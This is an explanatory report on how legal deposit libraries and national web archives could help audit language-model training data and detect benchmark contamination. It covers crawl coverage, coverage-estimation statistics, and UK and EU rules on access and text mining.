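# Using legal deposit collections to detect benchmark contamination and audit AI training data

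## What legal deposit libraries hold and what an audit of training data asks

Legal deposit laws require publishers to supply copies of their publications to designated libraries. In a number of countries, the law now also gives those libraries a right to copy websites. The resulting collection, called a deposit archive, includes printed books and newspapers, e-books, journal articles and web pages, usually with some record of when the library received or copied each one.

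Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from the kinds of text that legal deposit libraries collect, but most of their developers do not publish the text they use. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether a model learned from a particular novel or newspaper, or whether its training material already included the questions in a test it passed. Investigating these questions is called auditing the training data. A dated national collection of published text seems likely to help, but how much depends on what the auditor wants to know.

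### From printed books to websites

England has had legal deposit since 1662 (British Library, *Electronic legal deposit material available*, 2026). Six libraries in the UK and Ireland now have the right to a copy of everything published there: the British Library, the national libraries of Scotland and Wales, the Bodleian Libraries in Oxford, Cambridge University Library, and Trinity College Dublin. The right covered only print until 2013, when regulations extended it to e-books, online journals and the UK web.

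The Legal Deposit Libraries of the UK and Ireland aim to collect all published material and say they have largely succeeded, according to their joint framework for 2023 to 2030. Roughly half of the books and half of the journal titles they receive now come as digital files. Cambridge University Library explains that publishers switch one at a time, and once a publisher starts to deposit electronically, all its titles arrive that way. This matters to an auditor because software can search a deposited e-book, but a printed volume has to be scanned first. Print deposits continue, with over 195,000 physical items received under legal deposit in the year to March 2025, according to the British Library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025).

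According to the Bodleian Libraries' anniversary announcement, *Everything Forever*, the six libraries had collected more than 10 million journal articles and nearly 800,000 books in digital form, plus 1.3 petabytes (1.3 million gigabytes) of web data, by April 2023, ten years after the change in the law.

Other countries define their national web differently. Australia's deposit law has covered online material since February 2016. It extends beyond .au addresses, according to *Legal deposit*, a country list kept by the International Internet Preservation Consortium (IIPC).

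### How a web archive comes about

The British Library's *Legal deposit and web archiving* describes the crawl that begins a web archive. Staff load a list of starting addresses, or seeds, into a program called a crawler. The crawler requests the home page at each address, then follows links to deeper pages in the same domain. It stops at a set depth or a set amount of data per site, and it pauses between requests to avoid overloading the server. It cannot pass a login without a password.

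Once a year the libraries crawl every UK website they can identify, which comes to at least four million sites and several billion files. A site counts as a UK website if it has a domain name related to the UK (.uk, .scot, .london), gives a UK contact address, contains other information showing that its content was created in the UK, or is hosted on a server in the UK. The libraries crawl sites of particular political, cultural or scientific interest more often.

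Each stored copy of a page is called a capture, and one address may have dozens of captures made over the years. The archive saves them in WARC files, a standard container format that keeps the server's reply together with the address and time of the crawler's request.

An archive also keeps a capture index, a list with one line per capture that gives the address, the time and a fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the content. Two captures of a page have the same fingerprint if their content is the same, but a change as small as a new advertisement gives them different ones. The index does not contain the text, so an auditor can learn from it that the archive fetched something from a certain address on 12 October 2019, but must open the capture to see what. The Library of Congress (2026) counts both the captures and such indexes in the 5.7 petabytes of its web archive.

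Published totals for the UK Web Archive do not quite agree. Jackson (2023), in *UK Web Archive Technical Update Autumn 2023*, reported 1.16 petabytes of WARC files and logs up to February 2023, somewhat less than the figure in the anniversary announcement two months later. The latest total, in a conference abstract from about August 2024 published by the IIPC, is nearly 2 pebibytes (about 2.25 petabytes) and an estimated 18 billion files. That is hard to reconcile with yearly growth of around 0.2 petabytes. The British Library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022/23* (2025) gives 216 terabytes for that year, and the report for 2024/25 gives about 170. The 2024 total may include something the earlier ones left out, so it is safest to treat it as a rough size. Much of the volume will be images and page code, which are of little use for tracing text.

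In October 2023 a cyber-attack on the British Library took the UK Web Archive offline. Curators kept collecting with crawlers on rented cloud servers (Bingham, *The UK Web Archive*, 2026). Public search returned on 26 October 2026. So far it covers captures up to December 2022 (British Library, *UK Web Archive restored*, 2026), and readers can open most of them only in the libraries' reading rooms.

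### What a language model takes from its training text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability goes to "Paris". The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

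Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". Twenty tokens with a probability of one half each have a product of about one in a million. Because the product shrinks so fast, researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. A model therefore tends to assign a text a higher probability if it was trained on that text than if it wasn't. Many tests for traces of training rely on this difference, but it is hard to know what probability the model would have assigned without that training. Almost any model would assign a high probability to "Which of these is a renewable source of energy?", even if its developer never used the exam paper that contains the question.

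The training corpus is all the text used at every stage of training a model. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens from the web, books and computer code, much of it only once or a few times. Post-training uses far smaller sets, such as sample conversations, graded answers, and problems with solutions that a computer can check. The stage at which a text entered affects how easily an auditor can find it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the cases it examines, individual post-training documents leave stronger signals than pre-training ones. One explanation it offers is that developers may run the same post-training documents through the model many times. Exam questions with known answers suit post-training, so a leaked question might enter at either stage.

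Developers often announce a training cutoff, the date after which they say no text entered the corpus, but these dates can be imprecise. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to recover a research paper's idea from its bibliography, had to compare the papers' dates with the cutoffs of several models. Where a developer had given only a month, *Reconstruction* used the last day of that month. Where a developer had given nothing, it took the model's release date and subtracted 116 days, the shortest known gap between cutoff and release among Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Both choices put the cutoff late, so that more papers count as possibly seen.

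A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Contamination is the presence of its questions or answers in a model's training corpus. A contaminated model can score well by recall instead of reasoning. *Test of Time* (2025) also counts near-duplicates and content derived from the questions as contamination.

### Four questions that an audit can ask

An auditor who suspects contamination, or the use of a copyrighted book, may be asking any of four things:

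1. Was the text public before the training cutoff?
2. Was it in the training corpus?
3. Did it raise a test score?
4. Does a given output of the model depend on it?

These are easy to confuse, and an invented case helps to keep them apart. Suppose an English exam board puts a chemistry paper on its website in June 2019 and the mark scheme, which gives the answers, in August. The UK Web Archive's crawler fetches both in October. In 2022, researchers build a benchmark from school questions, including one from this paper. A model with a training cutoff of December 2023 then gets the question right.

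The archive's captures show that the question and its answer were on the open web in October 2019, four years before the cutoff. They also show that the question is older than the benchmark, so the model could have picked it up from the exam board's own page. A developer who truthfully reports leaving the benchmark's files out of training may still have trained on the question.

The captures cannot establish whether a question was in the training corpus. The library's crawler and the developer's crawler followed different links on different days, and developers discard much of what they collect because it looks low-quality or repeats text they already have. The question may also have reached the corpus from a revision site that the library never crawled. *Reconstruction* treats a date before the cutoff as an upper bound on what a corpus could contain, not as a sign that the model stored the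 text.

Publication dates are much better evidence that a text was not in a model's training data than that it was. *DE-COP* (2024), which tests whether models were trained on copyrighted books, treated books published after 2023 as certain non-members (texts not in the tested models' training data) and books from 2021 or earlier only as possible members.

Anyone who has the corpus can search it for test items. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes such a search, done before a small research model was trained. The search compared candidate training examples with six benchmarks and rejected any that shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens) with a test item and also passed a threshold for overall overlap. The final check removed 23 examples, 11 of which matched ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions much like the one in the invented case. The report does not call the result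 proof of zero contamination.

Even if the chemistry question was in the corpus, the model might have answered it correctly without having seen it, since school chemistry is not hard for a recent model. To show that the leak raised the score, an auditor needs to know how the model would have done without it. The cleanest way to find out is to train a second model on the same corpus minus the question, but this is far too expensive for the largest models. Researchers instead reword the questions and see whether the score falls, or compare scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff.

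The second kind of comparison needs only dates, so it could be run from an archive, but the results can be hard to interpret. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark of electronic circuits from public code repositories, has a recorded date for every circuit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could not be included in the comparison because no circuit in the fixed set was newer than its cutoff. The two comparisons that older cutoffs allowed showed no consistent advantage on the earlier circuits. *SGAnalog* does not present this result as an estimate of contamination, because the older and newer circuits differ in difficulty and an earlier version of a design may have been online before the recorded date. Searching an archive might turn up such earlier versions, but it would not remove the difference in difficulty.

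To say that a model's output depends on a text is to claim that the output would have been different without that text in training. If a model explains electrolysis in words close to those of the mark scheme, the wording may come from the mark scheme, a textbook that the examiners also used, or hundreds of revision pages that put it in much the same way. An auditor can use an archive to find candidate sources and put them in date order, but not to establish that the output depends on any of them. Some models also search the web while answering, so the source text may have played no part in training. *SGAnalog* deals with that route separately by showing the models blinded versions of the circuits.

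### The collections auditors use now

Auditors mostly work with text that anyone can download. The largest source is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives away hundreds of billions of pages. Its collection is a web archive with captures and a capture index, like the UK Web Archive, but developers train on it. OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020, drew on 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl data, and filtered versions of the crawl have gone into most large models since. A page that Common Crawl captured before a model's cutoff is therefore a reasonable candidate for membership in that model's training data. A capture of the same page in the UK Web Archive is weaker evidence of membership, since a developer is unlikely to have found the page in a reading room.

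For a few models, an auditor can look up whether a text was in the training data. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models in 2023 together with their pre-training text and the order in which the models processed it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, including post-training data. This makes these models well suited to trying out tests meant for closed models. Researchers can also plant benchmark questions in a model's training data and see whether a test detects them. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) advises keeping such experiments to research models. But the training data of the most widely used models is not public, and a test that works on Pythia may not work on a commercial system many times its size.

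Unlike Common Crawl and the open corpora, a deposit archive holds books and subscription journals that a crawler of the open web never reaches, and its dates come from a public institution that did not train the model. The British Library says that a large part of the UK's digital deposit consists of sole surviving copies. If an exam board takes down its old papers, a library's capture may be the only remaining evidence that they were ever online.

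The weak point of legal deposit collections is that the rules restrict their use by computer. *‘An Ark to Save Learning from Deluge’?* (2020), a book chapter on digital deposit, contrasts the British rules with the openness of Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, and finds that the rules largely shut out new ways of working with the material. The libraries' own joint framework records complaints from users that limits on remote access and data analysis push researchers towards collections outside the UK.

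This may be partly why no published audit of a model's training data appears to have used a deposit archive. Libraries are still working out their own position on AI. In *IIPC Web Archiving Conference 2026 report from the UK Web Archive* (Byrne, 2026), the archive's technical lead, Gil Hoggarth, wrote that the British Library was still trying to understand the risks and opportunities. In July 2026 the Conference of European National Librarians asked each national library in Europe how its text datasets relate to AI models (*Text Datasets and AI Models*, CENL, 2026). *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries* (Lu, Ridge, Kähler and Moreux, 2026), published in September, gives early results. The survey is mainly about text that libraries make available for reuse.

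Some research addresses related questions. *Methods to assess the UK government's current role as a data provider* (2024) examines how much government data sources contribute to the performance of AI models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) examines what copyrighted text contributes to models for Norwegian.

The closest example of a library auditing a model comes from Source Library, a digital library of old books that is not a deposit archive. Its staff estimated the probability that a model already recognised each book. The average was 0.10 for the 6,306 books with no earlier English translation and 0.83 for the 2,866 books with several, so a book's publishing history largely predicted the estimate. Source Library adds that its method detects whether a model recognises a work from any edition or quotation, not whether the model was trained on the library's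 own scan.

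## Checking how much of the relevant material an archive holds

An auditor who does not find a text in a deposit archive needs to know how likely the archive was to hold it. This likelihood varies a lot by country, type of site and year. Libraries are fairly open about what they miss, but the details are mostly in policy papers and the minutes of technical meetings.

### What counts as a national website

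The UK's tests for a British website are broad, but the crawler's coverage depends on the list of addresses it starts from. *UK Web Archive Technical Update* (Jackson, 2023) reports that the 2023 crawl started from 11 million addresses from Nominet, the registry for .uk names, and 27,059 from the curators' own records, including 13,460 "non-UK seeds". According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *How big is the UK web?* (2014), the British Library also planned to start finding .com and .net sites in 2014 by checking whether their servers were in the UK. A British blog with a .com address and an American host can still qualify, but the crawler may never visit it unless a curator adds it to the list.

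Teszelszky (2023), in *Understanding the history of national domain crawls*, interviewed staff at the Danish and French national libraries and found that French legal deposit law is based on where a publication comes from, while Danish law is based on who reads it. For the Danish team, "Probably a Danish person has seen it online" can be reason enough to collect a site. The Norwegian Web Archive selects sites by domain, author and language.

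| Country | What counts as national | Broad crawls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Names such as .uk or .scot, a UK contact address, other signs of creation in the UK, or a UK server | Once a year |
| France | .fr sites, plus other sites that French nationals or residents register or that come from French territory | Once a year |
| Denmark | Material in Danish, by Danes or for a Danish audience | Two to four times a year |
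| Norway | .no sites, and material by Norwegians or in Norwegian | Crawls of .no, as part of regular collecting since 2005 |
| US | No broad legal deposit of websites | None under deposit law |

Language is a very useful way for a small country to decide which web pages belong in its archive. Danish curators can claim a page on any server in the world if it is in Danish, and software can do much of the work of identifying such pages. They also use a list of 23,000 sites of Danish companies abroad. The UK cannot use English this way to identify its own pages. In the US, an auditor has to rely on the Internet Archive and the sites that the Library of Congress selects.

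### How often the crawlers come and how deep they go

Archive crawlers work slowly on purpose. The UK crawler usually requests one page at a time from a site, and no more than one or two a second, as Jackson explains in *What makes a large website large?* (2023). Even two a second is only about 170,000 pages a day, and a full crawl of BBC News takes weeks or months, during which the site keeps changing. As a compromise, the UK Web Archive let the long crawl run but fetched home pages and site maps again every day, so that new articles got priority.

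Size limits cut off much more. In Denmark, the first pass of each crawl is limited to about 10 megabytes per domain, according to the Royal Danish Library's *About collecting internet material*. Over 75% of Danish sites are smaller than that, and later passes return to the larger ones. Teszelszky reports that about 12,000 domains still reach the maximum, which staff adjust by hand, and that 100 to 200 sites are so large that the library crawls them continuously. The second Danish crawl of 2025 collected 885,735,274 documents, totaling 81 terabytes, according to NetarchiveSuite's *2025-07-08 Statusmeeting* (2025), the minutes of a group of national libraries that share crawling software.

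France limits its crawl by number of addresses, and the 2025 limit was 2,500 per domain (NetarchiveSuite's *2025-11-04 Statusmeeting* (2025)). The test run a month earlier started from a little over 6 million domains, and the finished crawl contained nearly 3 billion addresses (NetarchiveSuite's *2026-01-13 Statusmeeting* (2026)). The average was therefore about 500 addresses per domain, so no more than about a fifth of the domains can have reached the limit. But if an exam board had 10,000 pages of past papers, the crawl would miss at least three quarters of them, unless librarians had also picked the site for a smaller, more thorough crawl. Spain limits its crawl of .es sites to 300 megabytes per site and a depth of ten links (NetarchiveSuite's *2025-09-02 Statusmeeting* (2025)).

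These limits affect the largest sites, which are also likely to supply many of the pages in a training corpus. An archive could therefore cover 90% of a country's sites but a much smaller share of its pages.

A yearly crawl also misses material that appears and disappears between visits. *The Influence of Legal Deposit Legislation on the Digital Collections* (Cunnea, Hamilton and colleagues) cites an analysis of the UK Web Archive in which half of the archived material had vanished from the live web or become unrecognisable after one year, and 65% after three. Sometimes a library learns in advance that a site will close. When the blogging platform Typepad announced that it would close on 30 September 2025, the French national library compiled a list of 652 addresses from Google results and began an emergency crawl on 13 September. Access ended before the crawler had finished with 116 of the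 blogs on typepad.com, according to NetarchiveSuite's *2025-10-07 Statusmeeting* (2025).

### Logins, social media, video and dynamic pages

The yearly UK crawl leaves out everything behind a paywall or login. The National Library of Scotland says the libraries approach those publishers separately. Danish law gives the library free access to password-protected publications, and the library asks news sites to recognise its crawler's network address and let it in. French law forbids site owners from restricting the deposit crawlers. The Danish and French web archives therefore have a stronger legal basis for collecting subscription-only news articles than the British one does. For British articles, an auditor might have to look for the printed newspaper instead.

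The countries also differ over robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The UK crawler generally obeys it, but the Danish one doesn't because, according to Teszelszky, the library collected 40% less data when it respected these files in 2011.

UK regulations exclude sites that are mainly audio or video, such as YouTube and Spotify. This matters for text too, because developers can train on transcripts of videos. France collects videos and podcasts, but with difficulty. Its video crawl restarted in late 2025 after being blacklisted for almost a year, and saved just over 5,600 videos from 2,614 channels. In a Danish trial on Facebook, the crawler visited more than 4,000 pages without being logged out but could not open the text behind "see more".

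The legal deposit libraries of the UK and Ireland say in their joint framework that they cannot yet collect some types of social media or publications that work as dynamic databases. Cambridge University Library warns website owners that the crawler is unlikely to read material embedded from services such as Scribd and SlideShare. If a teacher posts a worksheet that way, the archive may hold the surrounding page but not the questions. In 2025 the UK Web Archive tried out Browsertrix, which Bingham says can capture interactive pages and social media posts that were very hard to archive before, but it will not fill the gaps in earlier years.

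### Sites that block archive crawlers

More and more websites block archive crawlers. Some of this blocking predates the current concern about AI. Jackson's autumn *UK Web Archive Technical Update* (2022) noted an apparent rise in automatic blocking a month before ChatGPT came out. Since then, publishers trying to stop AI companies from copying their work have begun to block archives too. *The New York Times* now blocks the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, calls the archive "collateral damage" in the conflict between publishers and AI companies, and says the publishers' worries about it are unfounded (*Wayback Machine Director*, 2026).

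A site's security software can block a crawler even when the library has a legal right to copy the site. NetarchiveSuite's *2026-04-07 Statusmeeting* (2026) records that large official Danish sites were blocking the national library's crawler and could not add it to a list of permitted visitors for security reasons. Blocking also forced a French video crawl to pause that spring. Spain's national library asked Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, how to avoid its blocks and its tests of whether a visitor is human. Cloudflare said the library could either register its crawler's name and network address or have the crawler sign each request with a cryptographic key (NetarchiveSuite's *2026-05-05 Statusmeeting* (2026)). By July, France was drawing up an overview of the blocks before its next national crawl (NetarchiveSuite's *2026-07-07 Statusmeeting* (2026)).

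None of these minutes names AI scraping as the cause, and it is hard to say how much of the blocking it explains. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web scraping tools, found that 15.9% of 1,104 Danish sites named at least one AI crawler in robots.txt and 4.9% named an archive or research crawler. A site can name a crawler to allow it, so these percentages are not blocking rates. The Danish library also ignores robots.txt, so only a block on its network address would keep it out.

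Coverage may well be falling, so an auditor's estimate based on pages from 2018 could be too high for pages from 2025. This harms an audit less when a site blocks AI crawlers as effectively as it blocks the library's, because its text is less likely to have reached a training corpus through crawling.

### Print and machine-read text

Books and journals that still arrive on paper, and nearly everything from before 2013, can't be searched by text until someone scans them. The National Library of Scotland alone holds about 13 million printed items from three centuries of legal deposit. The libraries' framework also describes delays in processing files from some publishers that already deposit electronically.

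Scanning introduces errors into the text because a program has to recognise the letters in the image. In *MajinBook*, Mazières and Poibeau (2025) discarded every PDF in their sources, about 78% of 77.6 million items, to get clean text for a research catalogue of books. They did this partly because of errors in machine-read text. They point out the same problem in HathiTrust, a shared digital library of nearly 19 million scanned volumes.

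Even a low rate of text-recognition errors can make a search for exact passages miss text that the archive holds. If the software misreads 2% of words, independently of each other, the chance that a run of 13 words is entirely correct is 0.98¹³, or about 77%. If it misreads 5%, the chance is about 51%. A long passage still gives the auditor many chances of a match, but a short exam question may offer only a few, and because errors tend to cluster on bad pages, all of those may fail together.

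### Why benchmarks fit badly, and what fits better

National archives are poorly suited to collecting most benchmarks. Researchers usually publish the questions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, or Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Both are run by American companies, so a British crawler that starts from .uk addresses may not reach them. Even if it did, a limit of 2,500 addresses per domain would capture only a tiny fraction of a site where millions of people store their work. The questions may also be in compressed data files, which an ordinary text search does not open.

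Archives have worse coverage of post-training data because legal deposit applies only to published material. Developers pay contractors to write some of this data and generate more with other models, and they may never publish it. The Royal Danish Library, for example, can collect subscription news but does not count company intranets as published.

An archive is more likely to hold the sources from which people make benchmarks, though this varies by source. It is likely to hold national exams, because the exam boards and ministries that publish them usually have national web addresses. The same is true of newspapers, at least in Denmark, where the library crawls almost all online news media at intervals from twelve times a day to once a week. For official texts, an auditor in the UK can also use the separate UK Government Web Archive. The National Archives says it captured 3,600 websites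 in 2025, up from 2,450 in 2020. Crawlers can still miss official documents. In December 2022 an editing change in the deposit libraries' system made their crawler stop looking for new documents on GOV.UK, and staff had to find the missing ones afterwards.

Legal deposit has traditionally been strongest for books, but a library's complete collection of them is little guide to what a training corpus contains. AI companies have acknowledged using shadow libraries, which are large collections of pirated books. By Mazières and Poibeau's count, 0.26% of the 15.2 million e-book files in two of the largest shadow libraries are in Danish, or roughly 40,000 files. The Danish national library should hold nearly all the Danish publications among them, along with many books that the pirates never copied.

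This approach may work best for smaller languages. The Danish web archive contains around 8,000 billion words, and the Royal Danish Library has published its first release of text for training Danish language models. Web archive material comes next, and the project's target is 300 billion words. If a developer trains on the released text, an auditor can check that text directly instead of estimating how much the archive and the training corpus overlap.

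### Earlier studies of web archive coverage

Most published estimates of how much of the web is archived are too old to use for today's models, but they show how much the answer depends on the sample. AlSum, Weigle and colleagues (2013), in *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language*, cite an earlier estimate that archives had copies of between 16% and 79% of the web. Their own study tested twelve public archives. They took addresses from the web directory DMOZ, the archives' own text search and records of user requests, shortened each address to the site's home page, and looked it up in every archive.

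The Internet Archive had between 79% and 98% of the home pages, depending on the sample. The Library of Congress had between 0.3% and 2.3% in the samples drawn from other archives' text search. National archives did much better on their own domains, and Iceland's and Catalonia's covered .is and .cat sites, respectively, about as well as the Internet Archive or better.

AlSum and colleagues warn that their samples favour the Internet Archive, which used DMOZ to find sites and supplied some of the user records. A test of home pages can also mislead an audit, because it counts a site as covered even if the archive has none of the site's other pages, and an exam paper is rarely on the home page. The study also drew on the British Library's selective web archive, and was done too early for the first full UK crawl to affect its results.

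### Measuring coverage for an audit

An auditor can get a more useful number by randomly sampling pages known to have been in a training corpus, since those are the pages an audit is about.

1. Take an open training corpus that keeps the address of each page, such as a filtered version of Common Crawl, and list the national addresses in it. For the UK, the simplest rule is to take everything under .uk, but this leaves out British .com sites, so the results should state the rule. Common Crawl publishes page counts by domain ending, which helps to check that the list is about the right size.
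2. Draw 1,000 pages at random from the whole list. Drawing 1,000 sites instead would give small sites too much weight.
3. Look up each address in the archive's capture index, trying the obvious variants (with and without "www", for example). Count a page as found only if there is a successful capture from before the training cutoff.
4. Report the share found, with its margin of error.

Suppose the index has 620 of the 1,000 pages. The estimate is p = 620/1,000 = 0.62. For a random sample of n pages, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

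p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.62 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.0153 and the margin of error is about 0.03. The archive therefore has a capture for about 62% of the pages, with an interval of roughly 59% to 65%.

The auditor should also open some of the captures, because some will be "soft 404s", pages that display a message that the content is missing while the server reports success. The Danish team has asked for its crawler to handle these better. If 90 of 100 opened captures contain the corpus text, the estimate drops from 62% to about 56%.

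Breaking the result down by type of site also helps. An overall figure of 62% could be the average of 85% for small business sites and 30% for large news sites, and an auditor interested in news needs the news figure. With only 100 pages in a group, though, the margin of error grows to as much as ten percentage points. The sample comes from pages that an open-web crawler reached, so the result does not apply to books, paywalled articles or post-training data.

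### How much a failed search proves

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a certain exam question was or was not on a national website before the cutoff. The search finds nothing. If the archive has 62% of such pages, it would miss a page that really was online 38% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the question was online falls to

(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.28

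So a failed search lowers the auditor's estimate from 50% to about 28%, which is weak evidence. Even that drop assumes that the page is typical of the sample and that a search always finds any page the archive holds.

The second assumption has often been wrong. Jackson's winter *UK Web Archive Technical Update* (2023) reported that the national crawls of 2016, 2018 and 2019 had been missing from the capture index until the previous few months. The files were in storage, but a look-up would have shown nothing from those crawls. The crawls of 2020 to 2022 had still not been indexed, because the library first had to move them from rented cloud storage. AlSum and colleagues had a similar problem in 2013 when they looked up the home pages of sites that the British Library's own text search had just returned. They found only 77% of them. In one case the archive had a page from a site but no capture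 under the plain home address. An auditor should therefore ask the library which crawls the index covers and look up a few pages that the archive is known to hold.

Searching for more pages adds less evidence when the same cause could have kept all of them out of the archive. If three unrelated pages had all been online, the chance of missing all three would be 0.38³, or about 5%, so finding none of them would be fairly convincing evidence that they were not all online. But if the pages belong to the same exam board, a single block or size limit could have excluded all three, and the chance of missing them all may be close to the original 38%. The same applies to different sites on one blogging platform or behind one security service.

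Related pages also increase the margin of error if an auditor saves time by sampling sites first and then taking several pages from each. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pages per site and ρ (rho) is the correlation between pages on the same site. With 100 sites, ten pages from each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 1,000 pages then give only about as much precision as 182 independent pages, and the interval around 62% widens to roughly 55 to 69%.

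## Getting lawful access to deposited texts

An auditor can search the catalogues of the UK's deposit libraries from home, but has to travel to one of the six libraries to read most of the texts the search finds. Running software over thousands of these texts probably requires the library's own participation under UK law, because a reader's ticket does not cover it.

### What a reader may do in the UK

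In the UK, section 7 of the *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003* forbids using, copying, adapting or lending deposited non-print material unless regulations allow it. According to the *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003 Explanatory Notes*, the ban applies to the libraries, people acting on their behalf and readers, and covers transferring the material to a third party. The ban on use applies even if the only copy is a temporary one in a computer's memory, so an auditor can't avoid it with a program that reads a page, counts its words and keeps nothing.

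The exceptions are in *The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013*. A reader may view a deposited work at a computer terminal on library premises, and the library may show each work on only one terminal at a time. The Agency for the Legal Deposit Libraries, a charity that helps publishers with deposit, explains in *User access* that this limit applies to each item in each library. On the web, an item is normally a single page. Six auditors in six libraries could read the same page at once, and one library could show different pages on all its terminals.

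New online material stays closed to readers for at least seven days. A copyright owner can also ask a library to withhold a work for up to three years, and can ask again later. The library must agree if it has reasonable grounds to think letting readers view the work would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Both rules restrict only readers, so they do not stop the library itself from working with the text.

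Readers are not allowed to make digital copies. The library can supply a copy to someone who signs a declaration of purpose, but the copy must be on paper unless the copyright owner agrees to another format. For research, the library can supply only a reasonable proportion of a work, and only one article from any issue of a periodical. If database right protects the source, as it might protect an exam board's searchable question bank, the library can't supply research copies.

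Under these rules, an auditor can still do a small audit by hand. Opening 100 captures at two minutes each takes a little over three hours, and the auditor can note whether each page contains a benchmark question without copying the page. An auditor working at a terminal cannot compare 10,000 benchmark questions with a whole year of crawls.

Lawful access is easier for copyright owners. A publisher that suspects a developer of training on its books already has the text and needs the archive only to establish a date. An exam board can permit a digital copy of its own old papers.

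### Whether the mining exception reaches deposited works

Many countries have a text and data mining exception, a rule in copyright law that allows copying for computer analysis under certain conditions. The UK's is section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, in force since June 2014. It lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The copy must carry an acknowledgement where practical. Passing the copy to anyone else, or using it for anything else, infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed. Contract terms that would prevent copying allowed by section 29A are unenforceable.

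A reader at a library terminal seems to have lawful access. Parliament also appears to have expected the ordinary copyright exceptions to apply to deposited works, because it gave the government a power to exclude them, which would be pointless if none of them could ever apply. Section 44A(3) of the 1988 act, which the 2003 act inserted, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that exclude exceptions in the same chapter of the act for particular activities with deposited material. Section 29A is in that chapter.

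The government does not appear to have used this power. The 2013 Regulations begin by listing the six powers under which the minister made them. All six are sections of the 2003 act, and section 44A(3) is not among them. In any case, the minister could not have been aiming at section 29A, which did not exist until 14 months later.

It is tempting to conclude that readers may mine the archive, but I think that goes too far.

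Section 29A provides only that a copy does not infringe copyright. The ban in section 7 is separate from copyright, and only regulations made under that section can lift it. The 2013 Regulations let a reader view the material but not copy it for analysis. The rule about contracts doesn't help either, because the ban is statutory. On this reading, the mining exception still applies to deposited e-books and web pages, but readers have no way to use it.

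The opposing argument is that section 29A is the newer rule and makes no exception for people whose lawful access comes from legal deposit. No court seems to have decided the point, and a library that depends on publishers' cooperation is unlikely to want to be the test case.

Section 7 covers only non-print material, so section 29A applies to a deposited paperback as it would to any other library book. A novel on paper may be legally easier to mine than the same novel as an e-book, although someone has to scan it first. As publishers switch to electronic deposit, more of each year's books come under section 7's stricter rules.

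Regulation 20 is the most promising provision for an auditor. It lets a deposit library use the material for its "own non-commercial research" on any subject. The Regulations define a deposit library to include a person acting on its behalf, so library staff could run an audit under this rule, and perhaps a visiting researcher working for the library could too.

The word "own" sets a limit, because it is hard to call research the library's if an outside client chooses the questions, pays for the work and takes the results. A joint study would fit that wording better if the library has its own reason to want the answer, such as learning how far AI developers have used the national collection.

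Regulation 20 also permits use, which section 7 treats as separate from copying. Temporary copies that are necessary for the use count as use. A program that loads each page into memory and saves only counts therefore carries less legal risk than one that builds a permanent corpus of text.

### EU law and four national libraries

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, including national libraries, copy works to which they have lawful access and mine them for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and the researchers may keep their copies securely to verify results later. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the owner has opted out.

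The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information. A search for leaked benchmark questions meets that definition.

Under Article 4, a newspaper that opts out to keep AI companies away from its articles also shuts out a commercial auditor who wants to check whether those companies respected the opt-out. The auditor would need the newspaper's permission.

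Both articles remove the copyright objection to copying by people who already have lawful access, but neither grants admission to a reading room. National deposit rules largely determine who has lawful access.

France's heritage code lets accredited researchers consult deposited works on the library's premises, at individual terminals reserved for them. The library may copy the works as needed to collect, preserve and show them. The French national library also has a DataLab, where research teams can analyse its digital collections with help from staff.

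In Germany, readers can open protected electronic deposits only in the national library's reading rooms in Leipzig and Frankfurt. But German copyright law lets researchers without commercial aims share a copy made for text mining with a defined group working on the same project, and with outsiders who check the quality of the research. Under section 29A, a British researcher would need the copyright owner's permission to do either.

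Denmark's web archive contains a lot of personal data, so the Royal Danish Library opens it only to researchers with an approved project. They can then work with it remotely, which the UK rules do not allow.

Norway is outside the EU, and its deposit law preserves publications as sources for research and documentation. The National Library of Norway's digital humanities lab provides word frequencies and short extracts from its digitised books, including many still in copyright, without releasing the full texts. Auditors in other countries would benefit from a similar service.

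### Whether an audit counts as research

Whether an analysis qualifies under section 29A depends on its purpose, not on who employs the auditor. A university team measuring how many exam questions leaked into language models is, under almost any interpretation, doing non-commercial research. If an AI company commissions the same measurement to advertise its model, the purpose is commercial.

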